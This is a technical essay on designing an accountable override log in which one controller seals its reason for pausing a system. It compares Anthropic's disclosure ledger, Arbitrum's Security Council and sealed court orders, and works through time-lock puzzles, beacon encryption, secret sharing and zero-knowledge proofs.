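Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. Each hash is the SHA-3-512 digest of a document in canonical JSON, with sorted keys and no spaces between elements. The document gives the finding's identifier, project, title, type of flaw, severity ratings, description, steps to reproduce the flaw, and several other details. Any field still unknown contains "null". Anyone can download a revealed document, hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

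Neither the published list of fields nor the revealed documents include a random value. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) reproduces in full the document for a flaw in the data-compression library c-blosc2. That document has 15 fields, of which six are null and none is random padding.

The identifier gives some accidental protection, because Anthropic keeps it secret until the reveal. It ends in eight characters, apparently from an alphabet of 32, which allows about 1.1 trillion combinations. If Anthropic picks them at random, an attacker who knew every other field could try them all in about 18 minutes at a billion hashes a second. If the attacker knew the day Anthropic created the document but not the second, the search would take about three years on one machine or a day on a thousand. Guessing a long description word for word is much harder, so most entries are probably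 safe, but a 256-bit random field would have made guessing infeasible for every entry and added only 64 characters to each document.

Some sealed documents contain very little text to guess. The one for a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, shown in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZZY4987K · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), has a title that breaks off mid-word and no description or technical details. The public page about the flaw has a long technical analysis, but the hash does not cover it. Part of that analysis describes a fix that wolfSSL's developers merged on 6 April, a day after the commitment date. A reader who sees the hash beside the analysis could easily think Anthropic had sealed all of it. To prevent the same confusion in an override log, B and C should reject a reason with empty compulsory fields and, when judging what A knew at 02:14, ignore any explanation outside the sealed text.

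#### What each stage reveals

Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a commitment date. After Anthropic sends the report, the ledger also shows the status, discovery date and severity ratings. The identifier, the project and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure window closes, normally along with the hashed document.

This resembles opening a reason field by field, but the early details come without proof. One hash covers the whole document, so nobody can check a severity rating against it until Anthropic releases everything. For example, Anthropic has published its analysis of a second wolfSSL flaw, but its *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) states that the company is withholding the hashed document because it mentions other findings that are still secret. The page gives 2 June as the reveal date, but the document was still missing on 1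 December. If Anthropic had committed to each field separately, it could have opened all the fields except those that mention the other findings.

Every hash stays in the ledger. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the hash and date remain in the table, struck through, and the text stays sealed. Anthropic may withdraw a finding because it was wrong or because somebody already knew about the flaw. It also withdraws the old entry when it edits a document, because the edited version gets a new hash and entry.

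That is reasonable for software flaws, where few people care about a mistaken report. In an override log, it would let A seal one reason at 02:14, replace it a week later with a better one, and withdraw the original without anyone having read it. A should have to open withdrawn reasons on the same schedule as all the others.

#### Dates and deadlines

At the launch, Anthropic (2026) said that the ledger let people prove when the company had committed to a finding. The entry for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system shows why this claim was too strong. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026) gives the commitment time as 06:19 Pacific time on 20 March. But the hashed document gives its own creation date as 14 May, so unless that date is wrong, nobody could have computed the hash in March. The document also gives 06:19 on 20 March as the time of discovery, which suggests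 that Anthropic copied the commitment time from there. The dashboard now warns that the commitment date comes from the company's own records and may be earlier than the hash. Neither the dashboard nor its guide mentions a timestamp from an outside authority, which would have made the dates provable.

Three weeks after the ledger's launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted ten findings still sealed after Anthropic's 90-day limit, with 168 more due in the following month (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, 2026). Garrity also noted that the ledger was missing the FreeBSD flaw, which Anthropic had announced in April. The flaw's page now gives 2 June as the reveal date, a week before Garrity looked for it.

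Garrity reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that by early September the ledger had received only two bulk updates, and that the reveal dates did not match the days findings appeared. The dashboard counted 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone could repeat these comparisons from the published data, and the FreeBSD entry supports the complaint about dates.

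Anthropic fixed part of this when it updated the ledger again in October and November, and the FreeBSD flaw now appears there. The company explains that some identifiers are missing because the disclosure window is still open or because the body that assigned them has not yet published them. It marks corrected patch dates as corrections. In November it also lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

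It is harder to judge whether the late reveals broke any rule. The c-blosc2 maintainers released a patch on 27 March, and the page gives 17 August as the reveal date, 143 days later. Garrity quotes the policy of the time as normally allowing 45 days after a patch, but it also permitted extensions and changes in special circumstances. The new policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, shortens the main limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. It still describes these limits as aims and allows exceptions. An override log should include the deadline and the reason for any delay. The fields Anthropic lists for the ledger include neither, so an outsider cannot tell a justified extension from a missed date.

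### Arbitrum's Security Council

Anthropic's ledger contains secrets but doesn't involve emergency powers. The blockchain network Arbitrum, which does, is closer to A's situation. Its token holders normally approve changes by vote, but its Security Council can act without one if at least nine of its twelve members sign. The network's constitution then requires the Council to explain what it did and why it was justified. The Council publishes no commitment beforehand. Anyone can see the action on the blockchain, and the Council gives its reason afterward in a forum post.

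| Action | Time from notice to action | What the report explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 7 days | Two flaws, the fix and a daily timeline | Who found the flaws |
| October 2025 | 2 hours 7 minutes | The flaw, the changed setting and a timeline to the minute | Who found the flaw |
| April 2026 | Not stated | How the Council froze the funds | Who asked for the freeze, when, and on what evidence |
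| May 2026 | 66 hours 26 minutes | The flaw, how it could be exploited and how the Council blocked it | Who found the flaw |

The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) describes how the Council released its reason in stages. Two flaws would have let an attacker stop ordinary users from making transactions. On 22 September 2024 the public learned that the computers running the network needed new software, and a day later that the software was a security patch. The Council gave the details only after it had upgraded the network on 25 September. It had also held back the new software's source code, from which an attacker could have worked out the flaws. In case an attacker found them anyway, the Council had a second emergency action ready that would have paused the affected type of program.

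The October 2025 action was much faster. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), eleven of the twelve members were available within the hour, and the Council changed one setting to prevent the network's computers from disagreeing about its state. The post lists all twelve members and the exact command.

The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the May 2026 action in enough detail for a reader to dispute whether there was an emergency. It explains that anyone could have sent a message that stripped the network of its ability to carry out major decisions made by vote. But the message would have had to wait seven days, during which the Council could have stopped it, and the Council could have repaired the damage afterwards. A critic could argue that a vote on the fix would therefore have been safe, though a vote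 would also have made the flaw public. B and C need this kind of detail to judge a pause. The Foundation published the report before the permanent repair was ready, because the emergency action had already blocked the attack.

The April 2026 action resembles A's pause most closely, because the Council acted against a particular person based on facts that users could not check. It froze 30,766 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) that it said belonged to whoever had exploited the crypto project KelpDAO. To do so, it briefly gave itself the power to send transactions in another account's name, moved the funds, and then removed the power. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the funds.

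The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes this mechanism precisely but omits when the Council learned of the case, how it linked the account to the theft, and whether anyone outside had asked for the freeze. One forum member wrote that authorities seemed to have requested it, and another complained that nobody had disclosed whether they were involved. The Foundation's post does not mention law enforcement, so official involvement remains unconfirmed.

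Four cases are too few to establish a firm pattern, but the difference has a plausible explanation. A software flaw needs much less secrecy once the network is protected, so the Council could describe it within days. Information about a suspect, or about whoever identified the suspect, stays sensitive for much longer. A's secret is of this second kind, so its opening is more likely to resemble the April report than the other three.

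The Council also requires nine people to agree before it acts, a safeguard that A lacks. But because the Council sealed nothing beforehand, Arbitrum's users cannot check whether the reasons it published are the ones its members had in mind when they signed. A's commitment would give B and C a way to check this.

### Court seals that nobody lifts

Arbitrum's users were watching when the Council acted. Without such scrutiny, seals can stay in place, as happens with secret surveillance orders in the United States. Frankle and colleagues noted that courts forget to lift many of these seals, and the law does little to prevent this. Under the federal statute on pen registers, which record the numbers a telephone dials, the judge seals the order "until otherwise ordered by the court", so the seal has no end date unless somebody asks for one. Investigators gain little by asking, and the person under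 surveillance usually does not know the order exists.

B and C are better placed because they know the system stopped at 02:14 and want to know why. But their interest may fade as staff leave, and 180 days after an override that affected nobody's work, few people may remember that a reason is due. The log should list the due date of every opening and send all three controllers a weekly list of the overdue ones. Garrity could count Anthropic's overdue findings within three weeks because the company had published its ledger and its time limit.

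A reminder helps if A has forgotten, but it cannot force A to open the commitment. Once A opens it, the commitment proves what A wrote and that the text existed by the time B and C signed, as long as the hash function remains secure. If A sends nothing on day 180, B and C have only 256 bits that they cannot read, and they cannot tell from them whether A has lost the random value, is protecting its source or never had a source.

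## Disclosure that does not depend on the party that acted

B and C can read the reason against A's will only if A gave up control over its disclosure at the time of the pause. The override rule can require this. A encrypts the reason and its random value under a fresh key *K* and files the encrypted text with the log entry. A then encrypts *K* so that others can recover it only through a long computation or with a number that a group of servers will publish on day 180, or divides *K* among escrow agents, who each release their share under agreed conditions.

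### Hiding the key behind a long computation

A time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), is a calculation that takes a long time however many computers work on it. A multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *N*. It picks a starting number *a* and a number of steps *t*, and computes

*b* = *a*^(2^*t*) mod *N*,

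where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. A then publishes *N*, *a*, *t* and the sum *K* + *b*. Anyone who finds *b* can subtract it and get *K*. Without *p* and *q*, the fastest known way is to start from *a* and square *t* times, keeping only the remainder each time. No squaring can start before the previous one ends, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one.

Because A knows the primes, it can replace the enormous exponent 2^*t* with its remainder modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and get the same *b* almost at once. Jane Street's *really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* reproduces a small example that came with a puzzle Rivest set in 1999. With *N* = 11 × 23 = 253, *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Someone who knows the primes can instead divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 10 × 22 = 220, get a remainder of 144,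 and find that 2¹⁴⁴ is also 71 modulo 253.

To choose *t*, A multiplies the delay in seconds by the number of squarings the solver can do per second. The delay here is 180 days, or 15,552,000 seconds. In 2019 a team using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, needed about 70 nanoseconds for each squaring of a 2,048-bit number, according to the mailing-list thread *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*. At that speed, A needs about 222 trillion squarings. The same puzzle would take other machines much more or much less time:

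| Machine | One squaring | Time to solve the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop processor with fast software | 350 nanoseconds | 2.5 years |
| FPGA of 2019 | 70 nanoseconds | 180 days |
| Purpose-built chip | 5 nanoseconds | 13 days |

The last row is a projection based on the talk *Hardware Accelerated RSA*, in which chip designers expected to bring one squaring down to single-digit nanoseconds. If B had such a chip, it could read the reason before the end of the second week, while C's laptop would finish almost two years after the deadline. A smaller *t* would speed up B and C by the same factor. A puzzle that takes the laptop 180 days would take the FPGA 36 days and the purpose-built chip less than three.

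Somebody also has to run the computation that solves the puzzle. Rivest and colleagues point out that a puzzle does not open by itself at a set time. If C starts solving a 180-day puzzle on day 100, it finishes on day 280. They thought the method best suited to delays of less than a month. The controllers could pay an outside server to solve the puzzle. Ristea and Murdoch (2023) aim to make such payments fair by combining time-lock puzzles with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can release payment automatically. But the server's operator would then be the first to learn the reason.

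#### The 35-year puzzle that lasted 20

Rivest's 1999 puzzle, LCS35, is the best-known test of such a delay. Its solution was supposed to open a time capsule in about 2034. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest says he estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in Java, and assumed that chips would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster after that. He therefore set the puzzle at about 80 trillion squarings.

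Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved Rivest's LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019. Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), give Fabrot's computing time as three years and three months. A second team, Cryptophage, solved the puzzle in May after two months of computing on an FPGA.

Fabrot's ordinary desktop processor averaged about 777,000 squarings a second, 260 times Rivest's starting figure. Rivest had allowed for only a 65-fold improvement by 2034. Nobody had found a way to skip any of the squarings. In *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the resources needed for one squaring had fallen by much more than he predicted.

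A 180-day puzzle is less exposed to that kind of error, because hardware changes little in six months. The gap between the two solvers is more worrying for A, because one machine was about 20 times faster than the other in the same spring, and A has no reliable way to find out what hardware B owns.

*Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring* (Wesolowski and Williams, 2020) proves that any circuit that squares 2,048-bit numbers must have a minimum number of layers of logic gates, however large the circuit is. The proof rules out instant squaring but not chips faster than today's. MIT replaced LCS35 with a puzzle that has about 1,000 times as many steps and a 3,072-bit *N*, along with 28 easier milestone versions. Gribok, Pasca and Langhammer (2023) solved the first 22 milestones with an FPGA. In *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, MIT now expects only that the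 full puzzle will take at least 15 years.

*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (Sayadi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing schemes are "step-lock" puzzles, because they fix the number of steps while the time needed depends on the hardware. The paper proposes tying the puzzle to one chip instead. Tiny manufacturing differences give the chip unique responses, and each response takes a known minimum time. A would query the chip once with a random input, and the solver would have to try one input after another on the same chip until it found A's, so a faster computer elsewhere would not speed up the search.

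Their prototype matched the predicted delays, but Sayadi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make such chips safe from machine-learning attacks that predict their responses. The controllers would also have to decide who keeps the chip. If A keeps it, A can refuse to hand it over, so disclosing the reason would again depend on A.

#### Why the size of *N* matters

The squarings delay B only while B cannot factor *N*. With *p* and *q*, B could use A's shortcut and open the puzzle immediately, however long a delay A had set. Unlike repeated squaring, factoring lets many machines share most of the work, so a larger budget speeds it up.

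The public record for factoring the RSA challenge numbers, which researchers use to test this kind of attack, was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, and 16 days later Weis factored an 896-bit number with the help of Anthropic's Claude (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies about 1,100 GPUs running at once. If A had used an 896-bit *N*, a well-equipped B could have read the reason on day 10.

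A 1,024-bit *N* would be little better. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports a cheaper way to factor keys of that size but adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates Lu's 862-bit number at about 74 bits of security, so factoring it takes roughly as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ keys. By standard estimates, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes more than a billion times as much work.

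*Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026) found no public evidence for rumours in December 2026 that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. But the flaws that AI companies reported to the US government remain unnamed, so A might prefer a 3,072-bit *N*. The larger *N* has little drawback, since each squaring is slower and A needs fewer of them for the same delay. A should also generate new primes for every override, so that nobody could open two puzzles by factoring one number.

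### Locking the key to a future public number

Where timing matters, Rivest and colleagues preferred trusted agents to puzzles. Each agent publishes a new secret value every hour and, on request, encrypts a message under the value it will publish at a chosen later hour. The agents do not store anybody's secrets. Anyone can compute all the earlier values from a published one, so an agent that misses an hour makes up for it with the next publication. In another version, an agent publishes encryption keys for future dates in advance and releases each decryption key when its date arrives. One key for every day of the next fifty years would take up about 3.6 megabytes.

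The randomness beacon drand makes the list of keys unnecessary. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, set it up in 2019 to produce random numbers that nobody can predict or influence. On its faster network, the group's servers publish a number every three seconds. Each one is a digital signature on the round number, which the servers make jointly, using a key that none of them holds in full. In drand's timelock scheme, this signature also serves as the decryption key for anything encrypted to that round. A encrypts *K* to the round that will take place 180 days after the pause, which is 5,184,000 rounds later. A needs only the group's public key to do this, so the servers receive no information about the deposit.

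The scheme relies on a pairing, a function *e* that combines two points on elliptic curves in such a way that

*e*(*xP*, *yQ*) = *e*(*P*, *Q*)^(*xy*).

Let *s* be the group's secret key, *G* a fixed point, *sG* the public key, and *R* the point obtained by hashing the round number. A picks a random number *u*, publishes *uG*, and masks *K* with *e*(*sG*, *R*)^*u*. On day 180 the servers publish their signature, *sR*. B and C can then compute *e*(*uG*, *sR*). This equals the mask, since both are *e*(*G*, *R*)^(*su*), so B and C can remove it.

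B could open the deposit early only if enough servers to make a signature secretly signed the future round. With 20 servers and a threshold of 11, B would need to win over eleven organisations that none of the controllers appointed. That is harder than bribing a few escrow agents, but the signing would leave no trace in the override log or anywhere else. The colluding servers could also open everything that other people had locked to that round, which may attract attackers who have no interest in A.

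If the beacon stops for a week and resumes with the same key, its servers can sign the rounds they missed, and B and C get the reason late. If it shuts down permanently and its members delete their shares of its key, *K* stays locked. A could guard against this by also giving *K* to escrow agents, but B would then have two ways to get *K* early.

Cryptography is the more pressing concern at the end of 2026. Anyone who could calculate *s* from the public key could open every deposit locked to the beacon. drand's curve, BLS12-381, has 381-bit coordinates, but its groups have only about 2²⁵⁵ elements, which is close to the size of the curves that Valsorda suspects are broken or badly weakened. The AI companies have not said whether their discoveries extend to drand's type of curve. If the discoveries do, B could read the source's name, so A should not lock it with drand alone until the details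 are public.

A deposit of this kind also opens to everyone at the same time. Outsiders who can download the log can read the reason on day 180, unless A has also encrypted it under a key that only B and C hold.

### Dividing the key among escrow agents

A single escrow agent could sell the key or lose it. Shamir's secret sharing (1979) divides the key among several agents so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about the key.

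Suppose *K* is 7 and A wants any three of five agents to be able to recover it. A picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².

The five agents receive the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three agents can work out its value at *x* = 0, which is the key *K*. The first three agents compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. For every possible key, some curve passes through any two given points, so two agents know no more about *K* than anybody else. In practice the numbers are hundreds of bits long, and the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime.

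The threshold has to balance two risks. Suppose each agent is corrupt with a probability of 5% and unavailable on day 180 with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. With three of five, the reason leaks early if at least three agents are corrupt:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

It fails to open if at least three are unavailable:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

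| Shares needed | Early leak | Failure to open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |

These figures are too optimistic if rivals appoint the agents. Suppose A and B choose two each, C chooses one, and every agent obeys the controller that chose it. If B decides to read the reason on day 10, it already has two shares and needs one more from the other three agents. If each of those agents has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 14%, about 120 times the figure in the table. On day 180, A can tell its own two agents to lose their shares. The reason then cannot be read if any of the remaining three agents is unavailable, which happens 27% of the time. If B and C work together, they have three shares from the start, enough to read the reason.

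The controllers could instead appoint one agent each and jointly choose the other two from outside. B's agent would then need two accomplices among the other four, and the chance of finding them would be 1.4%. If A's agent refused to take part, the risk of failure would rise to 5.2%. If B and C colluded, they would still need only one more share. Agents can also fail together for reasons unrelated to loyalty, such as when they store their shares with the same cloud provider or when one court can give orders to three of them.

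### Proving that the deposit is genuine

An agent cannot tell from its share whether it will help reveal anything meaningful. A could hand out five random numbers, or properly share a key that decrypts to a blank page, and B and C would discover this only on day 180. Rivest and colleagues recognised this problem in their own scheme, where the message could be "junk" even if the sender had proved that it shared the key correctly. Puzzles and beacons have the same weakness, since A can use either to lock up a meaningless message.

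A therefore has to prove that the shares are consistent and that the content they unlock opens the commitment in the log.

The first proof uses a group in which nobody can recover an exponent from a power, as in a Pedersen commitment. For the curve above, A publishes *g*⁷, *g*³ and *g*². The second agent, whose share is 21, checks that

*g*²¹ = *g*⁷ × (*g*³)² × (*g*²)⁴,

which holds because 7 + 6 + 8 = 21. A false share would fail the check. Publicly verifiable secret sharing extends this to outsiders. A encrypts each share under the public key of the agent who is to receive it, posts all five in the log, and adds proofs that each one contains the right value. B and C can then check the sharing minutes after the pause without asking the agents.

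For the second proof, A can use verifiable encryption, which combines an encrypted text with a zero-knowledge proof about its content. Here the proof shows that the text contains an *r* and an *m* that match the logged *c*, and reveals nothing else. The proof is simpler for a Pedersen commitment than for one based on SHA-256, because it can use the Pedersen commitment's algebra directly, while a proof for SHA-256 has to cover every step of the hash calculation.

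Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, designed such checks for a government that wants access to encryption keys under a warrant. A user puts the key into a "time capsule", which takes a known amount of computation to open, and divides the capsule among trustees. Each trustee can verify that it holds part of a proper capsule containing the right key, without learning anything about the key. The method can make any time-lock puzzle verifiable, so it would also work for a deposit that A locks with repeated squarings.

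B can also store encrypted shares from the log and try to break them for decades. For reasons that need lasting protection, A can divide the text instead of a key and send the shares to the agents privately. Two shares reveal nothing, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. The agents can check their shares against Pedersen commitments. One of these can be the logged commitment, in which case shares that pass the check also open that commitment. Because the shares are sent privately, B and C have to rely on receipts signed by the agents. If they require receipts from all five agents, at least three genuine shares exist even when two of the agents are lying.

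### Extending the deadline

Suppose that on day 170 the source still works at B, and the suspected employee has powerful friends there. If A used a puzzle, nobody can stop the disclosure, because B has had all the numbers since the night of the pause and its machine is ten days from the answer. If A used a beacon, the disclosure is just as hard to stop once B holds the encrypted key, because the servers can't withhold the round from B without withholding it from everyone else who uses the beacon.

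Escrow agents can simply wait. The controllers need a procedure that lets them do so without letting A stall forever:

1. Before day 180, an extension order enters the override log. It gives the new date and carries the signatures of whoever the override rule authorises to decide.
2. Each agent checks the signatures and confirms that the log accepted the order before the old deadline.
3. If there is no valid order, the agents release their shares on day 180 without waiting for instructions.

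Because the order is in the log, B and C know that someone has postponed the disclosure, and until when. The rule could also limit the number of extensions. If A has encrypted each field of the reason under a separate key, an order can delay only the fields that might identify the source, and the agents can release the rest on time. A could also lock the less sensitive fields to a beacon round three years away, so that no order could delay their release past that point.

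Long extensions raise the risk of a leak, because agents have more time to lose their shares or be bribed. If each agent has a 5% chance of exposing its share in every 180-day period, there is about a 4.7% chance that at least three of the five shares will have leaked after four periods.

The agents can reduce this risk by refreshing their shares. They jointly create a second random curve that passes through zero at *x* = 0, such as 4*x* + *x*², and each agent adds the curve's value at their own *x* to their old share. The first three shares change from 12, 21 and 34 to 17, 33 and 55. The new shares still give 3 × 17 − 3 × 33 + 55 = 7, but a thief who combines the old first share with the new second and third gets −8. If the agents delete their old shares after each refresh, an attacker has to obtain three within the same period. The risk over four periods then falls to about 0.46%, provided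 that an agent who leaks in one period is no more likely than the others to leak in the next. Agents can also use a refresh to hand over to successors, which matters if an extension outlasts an agent's appointment.

### When the agents themselves misuse the deposit

Refreshing does not help if three agents agree to open the reason in secret. Key escrow researchers have dealt with this danger since the 1990s. Bellare and Goldwasser object that the usual schemes rely entirely on the authority and its trustees to follow the rules, and that an untrustworthy government could replace a trustworthy one and recover every user's key at once. Their capsules make mass recovery harder because the trustees must do a large computation for each key even after pooling their pieces. They also show that in some earlier schemes an authority could do the slow computation in advance and then read a message as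 soon as the trustees cooperated. Dividing the capsule itself among the trustees prevents this, because nobody can begin the computation until enough of them have combined their pieces.

With only a few overrides a year, the expense would deter B less than it would deter mass surveillance, but the delay could still be useful. If opening the deposit took 20 days after the agents had pooled their shares, and A heard of the betrayal on the second day, A would have time to get its source to safety. Because of the same delay, the agents would have to begin the ordinary disclosure on day 160.

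In *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues focus on making misuse visible. They note that many escrow systems don't force agents to leave a trace when they use their keys. One earlier system for encrypted email relies on its custodians to log each decryption, although someone could corrupt the custodians or steal their keys, especially since the government knows who they are.

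In their own design, a committee holds shares of a decryption key and acts only after a request has appeared on a public ledger, with a zero-knowledge proof that the police have a valid warrant. An auditor can examine the requests later, and the public sees statistics. Committee members stay anonymous until they have acted, so a briber doesn't know whom to approach.

An override log could use a simpler version of the logged-request requirement. Fetzer and colleagues have to keep each request secret from the person under surveillance, whereas A, B and C should all know when somebody asks for an early opening. The agents would release their shares only for a request in the log, and A could object before they did. Hiding the agents' identities would be harder, because rival controllers will want to know who holds the shares. Fetzer and colleagues also do not consider their full design efficient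 enough for practical use, because its ciphertexts are so large.

Three corrupt agents could still ignore the request rule and combine their shares in private. Fetzer and colleagues limit this danger by leaving part of each secret with the system's operator, so that even a corrupt majority of the committee cannot read it alone. In A's case, the outside host of the log could hold that part. If the host is as reliable as an agent, the chance of an early leak falls from 0.12% to about 0.006%, but the chance that the reason fails to open on day 180 rises from 0.86% to 10.8%. Nearly all of that 10.8% comes from the chance that the host is unavailable. Keeping two copies of the host's part with separate organisations would cut the risk of failure to about 1.8% and raise the risk of a leak to only 0.011%.

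## Proving that a secret reason meets the agreed rule

B and C cannot tell from the commitment alone whether the sealed reason meets the override rule. A zero-knowledge proof can show them that it does within minutes of the pause, without revealing the text.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes using them in lawsuits, business deals and government oversight. Non-disclosure agreements mostly offer damages after a leak, which would not help A's source.

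### How a proof can convince without revealing the secret

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, here A, and a verifier, here B or C. It has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of making the verifier accept.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. More exactly, somebody who does not know the secret could write a record that looks just like the real exchange, so the exchange cannot contain the secret.

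Schnorr's identification protocol is a small example. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 23, and the powers of *g* = 2 then repeat every 11 steps. A knows a secret number *x* = 7 and has published *y* = 2⁷, which leaves 13. A proves that it knows *x* as follows:

1. A picks a random number *w* = 4 and sends *a* = 2⁴ = 16.
2. B replies with a random challenge *e* = 3.
3. A sends *z* = *w* + *ex* = 25, which becomes 3 after subtracting 22.
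4. B checks that *g*^*z* equals *a* × *y*^*e*. Here 2³ is 8, and 16 × 13³ also leaves 8.

An honest A always passes, because *g*^(*w* + *ex*) is *g*^*w* times (*g*^*x*)^*e*. Anyone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same *a* could work out *x* from the two answers. A cheat who does not know *x* can therefore prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, and real systems have about 2²⁵⁵. The exchange also reveals nothing about *x*, because B could have written a similar record alone by picking *e* = 2 and *z* = 5 first and then calculating the *a* that passes the check, which is 4.

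A log entry can't support a live exchange, so A computes the challenge itself by hashing *a* together with the public statement, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. A cannot choose a convenient challenge, because any change to *a* changes the hash. B, C or a court can check the proof years later. The hash has to cover the whole statement, including the number of the log entry, or A could attach an old proof to a new override.

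Similar steps can prove that a secret number stays under a limit. Suppose the source's report must be at most 24 hours (1,440 minutes) old, and it is 37 minutes old. A makes a Pedersen commitment to each binary digit of 37 and proves that each digit is 0 or 1, which shows that the number is not negative. A then does the same for 1,440 − 37 = 1,403. If the report were 1,500 minutes old, the difference would be −60. In the group's arithmetic, −60 becomes a number hundreds of binary digits long, too long for A to write in the 11 digits allowed.

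Software turns a longer rule into a circuit, which is a list of additions and multiplications, and A proves that its secret numbers satisfy all of them. In principle this works for any condition that a computer could check quickly if it had the secret data. The most common proofs of this kind are SNARKs, which stay short and quick to check even when the circuit is large. Their soundness, like the binding property of a Pedersen commitment, assumes that the prover's computing power is limited.

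### The override rule as a relation

The controllers must first write the rule as a relation *R*(*x*, *w*) between public data *x* and secret data *w*. A then proves that it knows some *w* for which *R*(*x*, *w*) = 1.

For the pause at 02:14, *x* contains the commitment *c*, the version of the override rule, the time and number of the log entry, and the action taken, a pause of up to 72 hours. The secret *w* contains the reason *m*, the random value *r*, the evidence, and the signatures on both documents. The relation holds if all of these conditions are true:

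1. *H*(*r*, *m*) = *c*.
2. The category in *m* is one of the eight agreed categories.
3. Two different officers on A's list of authorised officers signed *m*.
4. *m* contains the hash of the evidence, and a source on the list of enrolled sources signed that evidence.
5. The action is a pause of at most 72 hours.

The opening of *c* comes first because otherwise A could prove the other conditions about a text it never sealed. The length of the pause is public, so B and C could check it by reading the entry, but including it lets one program check the whole rule.

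To hide which officer or source signed, the controllers put the approved keys in a Merkle tree and publish its root. The circuit then checks a signature and an inclusion proof without revealing either. If the tree contains 500 enrolled sources, B learns that one of the 500 signed the evidence.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) defines permission for an AI agent's action as a relation of this kind between the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and the policy that applied. Leaving out any of these lets somebody reuse a valid proof where it does not belong. Without the agent's identity, another agent could present the proof, and without the exact request, a proof for a harmless action could authorise a harmful one. The paper's prototype implements only part of the relation and leaves out the circumstances.

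B runs the verifier on A's proof, using *c*, the time and the action from its own copy of the log and the verification key from the agreed rule version. If the verifier accepts, B and C know that A can open *c*, that two of A's officers approved the text, and that an enrolled source signed some evidence. They do not learn the category, the names or what the source reported. B does learn that A has a human source, because condition 4 allows nothing else. The controllers could avoid this by also accepting a signed sensor record, so that A would prove only that it has one or the other.

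### Proofs about secret court orders

Frankle and colleagues built and timed proofs of this kind for secret surveillance orders. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, with the date the seal expires. The agency that obtained the order then asks a technology company for the data. It posts a commitment to this request and a proof that the request matches the order. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment, hands over the data, and posts its own commitment with a proof that the order covered what it sent. The public can check every proof. The judges also compute joint statistics without pooling their files.

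The design assumes that judges follow the procedure but that agencies and companies may cheat. It uses three types of proof, which A could use as well:

| Proof | What it shows | Possible use for A | Size of the verification key | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The prover knows what a commitment contains | A can open *c* | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| Equality | Two commitments have the same content | A second override names the same suspect as the first | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
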